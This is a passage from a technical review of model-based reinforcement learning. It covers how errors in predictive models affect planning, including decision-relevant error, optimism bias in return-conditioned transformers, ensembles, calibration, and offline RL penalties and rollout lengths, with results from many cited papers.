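When researchers build the environment themselves, they know its true probabilities and can compute the best action in every state. They can then put one error into the lookahead model, keep the rewards and values exact, and see which decisions change. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) does this on an eight-by-eight grid, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. The best policy needs 11 to 13. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter for the decision: two coordinates each for the agent and the key, a flag for holding the key and a flag for the open door. The other six describe such things as a colour and a wandering object, and never affect the reward.

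### Where the error falls

Most of the models in the study apply the true rules and then add Gaussian noise to each predicted state, with one noise level for the relevant numbers and another for the irrelevant ones. The planner tries all 256 sequences of four moves in the model and scores the predicted state at the end of each one. It replans from the true state after every move. To score a state, it rounds the positions to the nearest cell and looks up the exact optimal value, so only errors in the lookahead model can cause a wrong choice.

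Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, measured as the mean squared error over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. In the better model, all the added noise was in the irrelevant numbers. A model with higher total error can also lead to better decisions. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with a model whose error was 1.86, nearly all of it in the irrelevant numbers, but 46% of the time with a model whose error was 0.11.

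Success depended only on the noise in the relevant numbers:

| Noise per step in relevant numbers (standard deviation, in cells) | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 93% |
| 0.20 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 37% |

Small errors do no harm because rounding removes them. Independent noise doubles in size over four steps, so at a noise level of 0.10 a coordinate ends up in the wrong cell about 1% of the time. At 0.35 this happens 48% of the time after four steps, compared with 15% after one. Accordingly, in tests with search depths of one, two and four moves, relevant noise did more harm in deeper searches, while irrelevant noise did none at any depth. A deeper search also compares more sequences, 256 at four moves instead of 4 at one, each with its own noise, which can increase selection bias. The experiment does not separate this effect from the build-up of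 noise.

To predict which models plan well, Wang, Fan and Huang define decision-relevant prediction error as

$$\mathrm{DRPE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

The weight $w_j$ reflects how much the optimal value changes, on average, when only the $j$th number changes. It is 0.29 for the agent's horizontal position, 0.10 for the door flag and zero for the six irrelevant numbers. The table gives rank correlations between model error and planning success, where −1 would mean that planning is always less successful with a model that has more error.

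| Models | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|
| 48 with added noise | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| 7 learned networks | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| All 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |

A single noise setting determines both the decision-relevant error and the success rate in those 48 models, which makes the −0.98 less impressive. Among the learned networks, neither measure ranked the models reliably. One network, trained without the irrelevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted away from the states in its training data.

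A low average error can also hide failures on rare events. Another network was trained on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included the agent picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for the key flag. The door opens only above 0.5, so every imagined route through the wall failed and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on that flag was 0.070, slightly below the 0.080 of a network trained on a balanced mix of expert and random moves, whose agent succeeded 75% of the time. The missed event may not explain the whole gap in success, because the balanced network was larger and its planner added noise to the predictions. Without that noise, its agent also went round in circles.

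Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, the colour determines which of two goals is safe, and reaching the other ends the run with a penalty. Noise on the colour, which was harmless in the first version, cut success from 97% to 82% in this one. The same amount of noise on a number that was still irrelevant had no effect, even though that model's total error was slightly higher.

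Using the measure therefore requires knowing which numbers matter for the task. A plain list of the relevant numbers worked as well as the exact weights, but adding one irrelevant number to the list weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Wang, Fan and Huang also tried to learn the weights from data, but about 40% of the total learned weight fell on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure was no better than total error.

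### Planning for the best or the worst response

A planner can also fail when its model includes every important outcome. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a car following another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70-metre mark, and otherwise it speeds up. The follower cannot tell which will happen. Its reward is the distance it covers in ten seconds, minus 100 if it crashes.

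Their method trains one generator for the follower's behaviour and another for how the world responds. Each generator takes a short code that stays fixed for the whole imagined future, with eight possible behaviours and four possible responses in this task. If $\hat R_{ij}$ is the predicted return of behaviour $i$ under response $j$, the planner chooses

$$\max_i\,\min_j\,\hat R_{ij}$$

and so judges each behaviour by its worst imagined response. This planner succeeded in 100% of runs, with an average return of 78.5, practically equal to the 78.6 of the best controller that had supplied training data. Replacing the minimum with a maximum, so that each behaviour counted at its best response, lowered success to 69% and the return to 46.6, and the car ran into the leading vehicle.

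The comparison isolates the harm of assuming a favourable response, but it does not show that planning for the worst case is right in general. A planner that scores each action by its worst response ignores probabilities, so it would reject an excellent action because of one very unlikely bad response. Here the dangerous response occurs half the time and a crash greatly lowers the reward, so a planner that averaged over the responses might have done as well, but Villaflor and colleagues did not test one. The worst-case rule also depends on the model generating the dangerous response. If the world generator had omitted the braking response, even the worst response it generated would have been harmless.

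### Why asking for a high return selects for luck

Villaflor and colleagues set out to improve methods that learn from whole recorded runs. The Decision Transformer is trained to predict the next action from the run so far and the return the run went on to achieve. To use it, one enters a high return and takes the action it predicts. The Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence, and is used to search for a sequence with a high return.

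If the recorded runs followed a policy $\pi_0$, a perfectly trained network conditioned on return $R$ gives

$$p(a\mid s,R)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\;p(R\mid s,a)$$

In the A-or-B choice, only B can return 2, so a network conditioned on a return of 2 always picks B, even though B earns 0.2 on average and A would earn 1. B's good outcome has a probability of 0.7, but it occurred in every run that returned 2. Conditioning on the return therefore changes the probability of the environment's response as well as the agent's action, and the agent controls only its action. A search over whole sequences makes the same mistake when it chooses the outcome along with the action. More data would not help, because the probabilities here are already exact.

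The driving task shows the consequences:

| Method | Average return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, wider search | 67.3 | 92% |

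When conditioned on the highest return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. With the default search, the Trajectory Transformer did little better than a network that only imitated the data. With the wider search, it got a higher average return despite some crashes.

A lower target return does not always solve the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions, all equally common in the data. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the runs that returned 1 came from this gamble, so a network conditioned on a return of 1 chooses the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

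They prove that such a network can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged:

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,\text{goal reached})$$

The ESPER method sorts the recorded runs into clusters, and trains the sorting so that knowing a run's cluster doesn't help predict the next state. This groups lucky and unlucky runs of the same behaviour together, and the network learns to act on the cluster's average return instead of a single run's return. On a scale where the best possible policy scores 1, ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game, 0.99 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on the raw return scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also conditions only on what the agent controls, and proves that the resulting policies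 achieve the return they are asked for, but its method still cannot combine good parts of different mediocre runs into a better one.

A newer result explains why the technique often works anyway. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies policies that imitate only the successful runs, where success is a yes-or-no event. With $Q(s,a)$ as the probability of success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ as its average over the old policy's actions, the new policy is

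$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Russo proves that this exact form never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%.

The guarantee covers only the event that counts as success. Suppose the data contain A and B equally often, for an average reward of 0.6. If success means earning at least 1, the new policy picks A 59% of the time and the average reward rises to 0.67. If success means earning at least 2, the policy always picks B, so the success rate doubles from 35% to 70% but the average reward falls to 0.2. This is consistent with the theorem. Russo warns that this mismatch can arise when people use a threshold to convert a numerical return into success or failure.

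### One mode or several

Predictors that merge distinct outcomes cause a different error. In *Focused Model-Learning and Planning for Non-Gaussian Continuous State-Action Systems*, Wang, Jegelka and colleagues (2016) simulated an object that moves five units forward at each push. It also drifts five units left with probability 0.6 or right with probability 0.4, with a little noise around each landing point. They drew samples from these known dynamics and fitted either one Gaussian or two. A single Gaussian with the correct mean and variance peaks one unit left of centre, where the object rarely lands. Its sideways standard deviation is 5.1, compared with 1.4 around each real landing point.

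The planner with the single Gaussian detoured around obstacles that the object would almost never have hit. The two-Gaussian model gave higher rewards and success rates in 500 simulated runs per policy. Huang's planner with one broad Gaussian was overcautious in the same way.

More modes did not always help. In *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of model in two driving problems. In one, a car on an icy road may swerve to either side if it exceeds a certain speed. In the other, an oncoming car at an intersection turns left or right with equal probability, and the agent has to slow down in case it turns left. Unlike Wang, Jegelka and colleagues, they learned the models from data collected during training.

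They also trained a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a transition is real rather than generated by the model. For an ideal classifier, $D/(1-D)$ equals the transition's true probability divided by its probability under the model. Weighting each imagined transition by this ratio corrects the value estimate, as long as the model assigns nonzero probability to every transition that can occur. Their full method also trains the model to fit high-return runs more closely.

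| Average return | Icy road, one mode | Icy road, several modes | Intersection, one mode | Intersection, several modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 0.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Discriminator only | 4.9 | 3.3 | 87.8 | 60.2 |
| Full method | 2.3 | 7.9 | 46.8 | 97.7 |

With ordinary planning, the several-mode model was far better on the icy road and far worse at the intersection. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the one-mode result at the intersection has a standard error of 22. A flexible model apparently does not guarantee a better decision when the agent has to learn it from limited data, and having the right number of modes explains only part of these differences.

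Random predictions can help a planner for reasons other than capturing multiple modes. *FF-JEPA* (2026) compares a deterministic predictor of intermediate goals with a diffusion-based one, which draws a different goal each time. In the Basement environment, the robot sometimes got stuck on a corner with the deterministic version because it kept predicting the same goal. With the diffusion version, new goals were drawn until the robot got free. One draw per planning step worked as well as four or eight, which suggests that the benefit came from drawing repeatedly over time. The randomness seemed to do harm in the other environments, and a single mode was a reasonable approximation in every environment.

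### Values from states that cannot occur

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) examines how learning from imagined transitions to impossible states affects a Dyna agent. The test environment, Borderworld, is a 42-by-42 grid with a central goal that gives a reward of 1 and a border that the agent can never enter. The model is perfect except for a planted flaw that lets the agent walk into the border. All value estimates start at 1.

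The ordinary update moves the value of a real state and action towards

$$\hat r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the imagined reward and next state. For a step into the border, this target starts at $\gamma$, the same value as a position two moves from the goal. The agent therefore heads for the border. Real experience can't correct the border's value because the agent never gets there.

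Aminmansour and colleagues compared versions of Dyna that simulate forwards or backwards from real states and update over one step or several. Three versions moved the values of real states towards those of simulated ones, and all three stopped improving early in runs of 250,000 steps. A version that simulates backwards and always updates towards the value of a real state kept earning rewards, as did a simpler version that simulates only one step back. The model had the same flaw in every version, so the failure came from combining an impossible prediction with an untested value.

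The results are more mixed with learned models. The three vulnerable versions did worse than an agent with no model on two standard control problems, Catcher and Puddleworld, but two of them did better than it on Cartpole. The one-step backward version also did badly on Puddleworld, although it never relies on imagined values. Updates over several backward steps spread information about rewards faster, so protection from false values may not be their only advantage.

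Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) later found a similar failure with no model error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they took agents that learn from a fixed dataset and short imagined rollouts, and replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. The agents failed in most environments. Some states can appear only at the last step of a short rollout, so the agent uses their values as targets but never updates them. Because the agent favors high values, it then pursues the states whose values are most overestimated.

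False rewards could have explained the exploding value estimates only if the imagined rewards had been around 100 million, but they stayed below 10. Existing methods had controlled the problem by penalising uncertain predictions, but these penalties vanish when the model is perfect. Sims and colleagues instead lower the value estimates directly, and their agents also perform well with the true dynamics. An agent that improves when uncertain predictions are penalised was therefore not necessarily held back by a bad lookahead model.

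### From planted faults to larger systems

The designers of these problems change one thing at a time, so they can show that a particular fault can cause a bad decision and whether it makes the agent reckless or too cautious. They also choose how often the fault matters. In the driving task, the leading car brakes in half of all runs, so a policy that ignores braking fails half the time.

Villaflor and colleagues also tested their methods in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, on routes through a town that was not in the training data. A Decision Transformer asked for the highest return completed 92% of the routes, with a standard deviation of 7 points across training runs. Simple imitation completed 95%, the Trajectory Transformer 89%, and planning for the worst response 96%. As in the toy task, the optimistic methods did worse, but by a few percentage points rather than 50. On simulated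 walking and running, where the same action nearly always has the same result, planning for the worst response did not help, averaging 72.9 against the Trajectory Transformer's 78.9. Paster and colleagues note that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data are similarly close to deterministic, so good scores on them are weak evidence of how well an agent handles chance.

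## Control agents retrained with better or more cautious predictors

In larger control problems, researchers usually cannot compute the best action in every state, so they change the predictor, keep the task and the planner the same, and compare the rewards the agents earn. Most of these experiments use simulated robots, such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg. If the reward rises, the predictor mattered, but it is harder to tell which of the old predictor's errors had lowered the reward, because the new predictor usually differs from it in several ways at once.

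### Recalibrating the probabilities

The calibration theorem of Malik and colleagues holds only under narrow conditions, but their procedure for correcting a model works with almost any agent that plans with probabilities. It repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts with its current model and adds the new transitions to its data.
2. The algorithm splits the data into a training set and a calibration set.
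3. It trains the transition model on the training set.
4. For each transition in the calibration set, it computes $F_{s,a}(s')$, the share of the model's predicted distribution that lies below the real next state. It then fits a function $R$ such that $R(p)$ is the fraction of these shares that are at most $p$.
5. It replaces the predicted distribution $F$ with $R(F)$.

If 25% of real outcomes fall below the model's 10% quantile, $R$ maps 0.10 to 0.25, so the corrected model gives outcomes below that quantile a 25% probability. The same $R$ applies in every state, so it can correct a model that is overconfident everywhere, but not one that is overconfident in some states and underconfident in others. It also cannot add probability to outcomes that the model gives zero probability, because $R(F)$ is flat wherever $F$ is flat. When states have several coordinates, Malik and colleagues fit a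 separate $R$ to each, which does not correct errors in how the coordinates vary together.

In their inventory test, an agent orders perishable goods for a shop. They trained a network to predict sales of the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain over the next five days. Each day, the agent compared 5,000 random sequences of orders, scored each on 300 sampled futures, and placed the first order of the best sequence. Each wasted unit and each unit of unmet demand lowered the score by one point. As a further comparison, they tested a rule of thumb that kept the stock at 1.5 times the expected demand.

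| | Calibrated model | Uncalibrated model | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Cumulative reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the combined loss by 18%. The uncalibrated agent ordered too little, so it wasted less but ran out far more often. This task suits calibration unusually well, because customers' demand doesn't depend on what the shop orders. A model calibrated on past sales therefore stays roughly calibrated when the ordering policy changes.

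Malik and colleagues also tested bandit problems, in which an agent sees a description of the situation, picks one option and receives its reward immediately. The algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that rewards are linear in the description and picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Recalibration changed the total reward by less than 0.2% on two synthetic datasets that satisfied this assumption. It helped on four real datasets, most of all on Census, where it raised the reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. On Covertype, another of the real datasets, at steps where only the recalibrated version chose the best option, the uncorrected version had underestimated that option and overestimated the one it picked. These problems involve no rollouts, so the gains come from better estimates of single rewards and from the exploration they guide.

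### Several models instead of one

For robot control, Malik and colleagues started from PETS, a planner that already represented two kinds of uncertainty. Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS separates noise, the chance in the environment that remains however much data the agent collects, from ignorance, which comes from having too little data. A network that outputs a mean and a variance for the next state can learn the noise, but its variance is arbitrary far from its training data. Chua and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of five such networks, each on a different random resample of the same transitions. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce.

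To score a plan, PETS makes many copies of the present state, called particles, and assigns each to a network. It draws each particle's next state from its network's prediction and repeats this to the end of the plan. If every particle keeps its network $b$ throughout, the spread of the predicted states splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_t)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\left[\mathrm{Var}(s_t\mid b)\right]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\left(\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid b]\right)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

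If two networks predict average positions of 3 and 5, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 2. Half of that comes from noise, and the other half comes from the networks' disagreement, which reflects limited data. More data would remove only the disagreement.

Chua and colleagues also tried drawing a new network for each particle at every step. Suppose half the networks predict that a push moves an object 1 cm left and the other half predict 1 cm right. After ten pushes, particles that keep their network end up 10 cm left or right of the start. With a new draw at each push, the disagreements partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the final positions is only 3.2 cm.

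PETS averages the reward over all particles, so a plan that scores well under only one network's predictions gets a modest overall score. It matched the final performance of leading model-free methods on several tasks, and on HalfCheetah it needed an eighth as much data as one of them, Soft Actor-Critic.

The table compares PETS with several variants. Merging turns all the particles into a single Gaussian after each step. The deterministic networks predict one next state without a variance. HopCast is a newer predictor from Shahid and Fleming's *HopCast* (2025). They took the other figures in the table from Chua and colleagues.

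| Reward | PETS | PETS with merging | Deterministic networks | HopCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,100 | 200 | 3,950 | 7,170 |
| Pusher (robot arm) | −46 | −46 | −93 | −45 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −43 | −45 | −96 | −44 |
| Cartpole | 183 | 181 | 181 | 181 |

Merging the predictions ruined the agent's performance on HalfCheetah but made almost no difference on the other tasks. The merged predictions may not explain the whole gap on HalfCheetah, because each agent collects its own training data and a bad planner collects worse data.

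The gain over deterministic networks in the table is real, but it probably doesn't come from predicting correct probabilities for chance events. PETS adds variances to represent noise, but Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that most tests of this kind use environments with no noise. They suggest that the variance helps in other ways, for instance because a lower limit on it blurs the predictions and makes them harder to exploit. They also found that deterministic networks did as well or better when trained on several predicted steps instead of one.

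Malik and colleagues added their correction to a close variant of PETS. On HalfCheetah, the corrected agent came near the best known reward after about 180,000 steps, using half the data that the previous leading method needed. Their plots show the highest reward reached so far, which hides any later decline. On Cartpole, the corrected model also predicted more accurately in early trials, so better calibration was not the only change.

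HopCast suggests that better calibration may add little once an ensemble is in place. It pairs a deterministic predictor with a memory of past errors. At each step it retrieves errors from similar situations and uses them to correct the prediction and give it a range. Across five simulated physical and biological systems, its average calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.075 for ensembles with trajectory sampling. But when Shahid and Fleming put it into the PETS planner, the rewards were nearly the same. They did not report calibration on the control tasks, so HopCast's advantage may not have carried over.

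### Plans that exploit an ensemble

Averaging over networks helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Lutter and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, using a fixed set of 500 recorded episodes. They tuned the planner on the true simulator and kept those settings for every learned model. The planner had no critic, so errors in learned values could not affect it. With deterministic networks, an ensemble doubled the reward on Ball in Cup, where the agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup, and raised it by up to 20% on the other tasks where planning worked. Using more than five networks brought little further gain.

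The planner still exploited the models. It frequently predicted more reward than it received, which rarely happened when it planned with the true simulator. In one common failure on Ball in Cup, the plan relied on the ball passing through the bottom of the cup. The models predicted this collision correctly for recorded sequences of actions, but the search found a sequence for which they did not. On a simulated humanoid, no learned model was good enough, and the planner found actions that made the predicted body float in mid-air. All the networks had learned from the same recordings, which contained few examples of the unusual movements the search later tried.

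As in the grid with the key and the door, a better fit to the data didn't always improve the decisions. Lutter and colleagues trained models to predict more and more steps ahead. The squared error kept falling, but on most tasks the reward was highest when the models were trained to predict three to five steps ahead. On Ball in Cup, only models with a coarse time step led to a high reward, even though their squared error was ten times that of models with finer steps. The agent needs a model in which the ball can't pass through the cup, even if the model doesn't predict exactly how the ball bounces.

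Lambert and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model's likelihood is also a poor guide to the reward its planner earns, and called this objective mismatch. Likelihood weights every recorded transition equally, but the return depends on the transitions that determine which plan is better. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) therefore trains the predictor on values. The model learns to predict a next state whose value is close to the lowest among the states near the recorded one. This makes the predictor itself cautious, but it also makes its predictions deliberately inaccurate.

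### Short rollouts, penalties and stopping rules

Instead of improving the predictor, an agent can rely on it less. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, did this by limiting how far ahead the model predicts. Their algorithm, MBPO, picks a state that the agent has really visited, lets the current policy act in the model for $k$ steps from there, and trains the policy on many such short rollouts. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference, in total variation, between the current policy's actions and those of the policy that collected the data. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average error per step under the current policy, at the step where it is largest, and let rewards be at most $r_{\max}$ in size. Their bound on the real return $J$, in terms of the return $J_k$ with $k$-step rollouts, simplifies to

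$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J_k(\pi)-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The left term in the bracket accounts for starting rollouts from an old policy's states, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The right term accounts for model error. At γ = 0.99, the bound for five-step rollouts multiplies the model error by 500, while the corresponding bound for full rollouts multiplies it by 9,900.

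According to the bound, one more step after $k$ steps is worthwhile if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi=0.05$ and $\epsilon_m=0.04$, the best length is 23 steps. If the model's error is at least as large as the change in policy, the best length is zero, meaning the agent should not use the model. Janner and colleagues first derived a more pessimistic bound, which assumed the worst about the model's error under a new policy, and with that bound the best length was always zero. They justified using the model only after measuring how fast its error grows as the policy changes. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

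MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. Its drawback is that its short rollouts provide only a few steps of imagined reward. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which a policy that maximises reward within very short rollouts becomes short-sighted. MBPO also depends more on its critic as the rollouts get shorter.

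MBPO can correct some of its mistakes by acting in the real environment and learning from the result, but offline agents have only a fixed set of recorded transitions. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), offline agents' value estimates stayed far from their actual returns throughout training, although on one task the overestimate did little apparent harm.

*MOPO* (2020) deals with the offline problem by subtracting a penalty from each imagined reward:

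$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's return in the model and $U(\pi)$ for its expected discounted sum of $u$ there. If $\lambda U(\pi)$ is at least as large as the error in every policy's return, then for the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return and any other policy π

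$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-\lambda U(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)-\lambda U(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-2\lambda U(\pi)$$

The agent therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable.

The guarantee holds only if $u$ is at least as large as the true error, which no offline agent can check. In practice, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes, MOPO used the largest amount of noise that any network in the ensemble predicted. In the A-or-B choice, this measure would penalise B for being a gamble even if the model had its odds exactly right. If every network had dropped B's bad outcome, the predicted noise and the penalty would both be zero, although the model would overrate B by 1.8. The method can also be too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*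 (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include expert behaviour. Penalties are still in use, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines one with a standard policy-training algorithm for real robots.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the gradual penalty with a stopping rule. It compares the predictions $f_i$ of the networks in an ensemble and treats a state and action as unknown if

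$$\max_{i,j}\left\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\right\|>d$$

An unknown action leads to an imagined halting state with a reward of −κ at every step forever. The action's score is then its immediate reward minus $\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, a penalty of 99 for κ = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the threshold $d$ is too high, prediction errors still distort the scores, but if it is too low, the agent can do little more than repeat what the data contain.

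*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses two slot machines to show how caution can reduce an agent's reward. The recorded data covered only one machine, which paid out half the time. An ensemble trained on these data was about ten times as uncertain about the other machine. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent never tried that machine, even when it paid out more often. An agent that had no penalty and remembered its own results tried the unknown machine briefly, then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the unknown machine was worse and clearly more when it was better.

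### Is model error what these methods fix?

Sims and colleagues questioned whether such penalties work by controlling model error. Their agents with short rollouts had failed even with the true dynamics, because of untested values at "edge-of-reach" states, which appear only at the end of a rollout. The table gives scores for MOBILE, then the best of the penalised methods, and for their own method, RAVL. Each score is an average over three datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data on which 100 is roughly expert level.

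| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

RAVL has no penalty on the model's uncertainty. It trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates as the value of the next state:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_i Q^i(s',\pi(s'))$$

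The critics disagree most about states whose values they never update, so taking the minimum lowers those values in particular.

Sims and colleagues isolated the cause more directly in a small test problem, where an agent moved a point around a plane. The task lasted 30 steps, and the agent trained on exact 10-step rollouts. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it ended up ignoring the reward. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

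The evidence from D4RL is less direct, because replacing the learned model with the true dynamics removes the penalty along with the model's errors. MOBILE's collapse therefore doesn't prove that model error was harmless before the replacement. Sims and colleagues add that existing penalties tend to be large where their critic networks disagree, so the penalties may have been limiting value errors by accident. They also acknowledge that learned models are highly accurate on these benchmarks, and that an agent may need both kinds of caution where models are less accurate.

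### Longer rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but propose a different remedy. After $H$ imagined steps, the training target for a value is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H\,Q(\hat s_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H})$$

The critic's estimate at the end of an $H$-step rollout has weight $\gamma^H$. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. Longer rollouts therefore make the target depend less on an untested value and more on the model's predicted rewards, which helps only if those rewards are still accurate that far ahead.

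NEUBAY trains 100 networks and uses one for each whole rollout. It stops the rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already adapted MBPO's rollouts to the places where the model seems reliable, but NEUBAY also removes the fixed limit on their length. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalise stopping and instead uses the critic's value at that point. It also normalises the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In one test without this normalisation, the predicted states diverged after about 10 steps.

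Ni and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and averaged the scores over 12 D4RL datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking.

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard NEUBAY | 80.1 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 |
| Penalty of strength 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty of strength 1 | 73.1 |
| Penalty of strength 5 | 57.4 |
| Stop above the 99.9% quantile of disagreement | 69.6 |
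| Stop above the 99% quantile | 45.1 |
| Stop above the 90% quantile | 22.5 |

Stopping rollouts earlier hurt performance the most, even though it keeps the agent away from the model's worst predictions. The agents that failed had greatly overestimated values, which supports Sims and colleagues' view that the ends of rollouts are a major source of problems. At low strength, the penalty had little effect on average, but its effect varied widely. With a suitable penalty, the score on one Hopper dataset rose from 54.2 to 105.8, so uncertainty about the model can still matter in an agent designed for long rollouts.

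Other papers also question the rule that rollouts must be short. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) found that errors need not grow exponentially if the policy reacts to the simulated states instead of following a fixed list of actions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) tries to get long rollouts from fewer predictions by using a model that predicts the result of several actions at once, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

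On the same 12 datasets, Ni and colleagues list average scores of 70.3 for MOPO, 80.0 for MOBILE and 83.6 for VIPO, a penalised method from 2025 that had the highest average. EDAC, which uses no model, scored 76.0. NEUBAY scored 80.1 without a penalty, so a penalty isn't always needed, but this doesn't show that omitting one is generally better. On datasets with medium-quality behaviour, NEUBAY was among the best methods for 5 of the 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze with few rewards, it averaged 28.8, while the best model-based competitor reached 64.9. Adding a penalty made NEUBAY's results there worse.

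All these scores probably overstate how well the methods perform. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the trained agents in the true environment, which they note is common practice among the methods they compare. An agent with only recorded data could not be tuned this way, and reporting the best of several tested settings also adds selection bias.

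## Experiments on guided image generators and robot action models

The exact soft value is unknown for a large image generator, so most tests of steering compare the rewards of the finished pictures. A higher reward may come from more accurate value estimates, but it can also come from generating more candidates and keeping the best, or from steering so hard that the pictures exploit flaws in the reward model.

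### Small generators with a known target

In small problems, researchers can calculate the tilted distribution and check whether the samples match it. Kim used a two-dimensional generator with three clusters of outputs and rewarded one of them. In the value network's training data, that cluster held only 3% of the points and was in the wrong place. All methods started from the correct tilted distribution at a high noise level, which rules out errors from the starting noise. Each method used its best steering strength.

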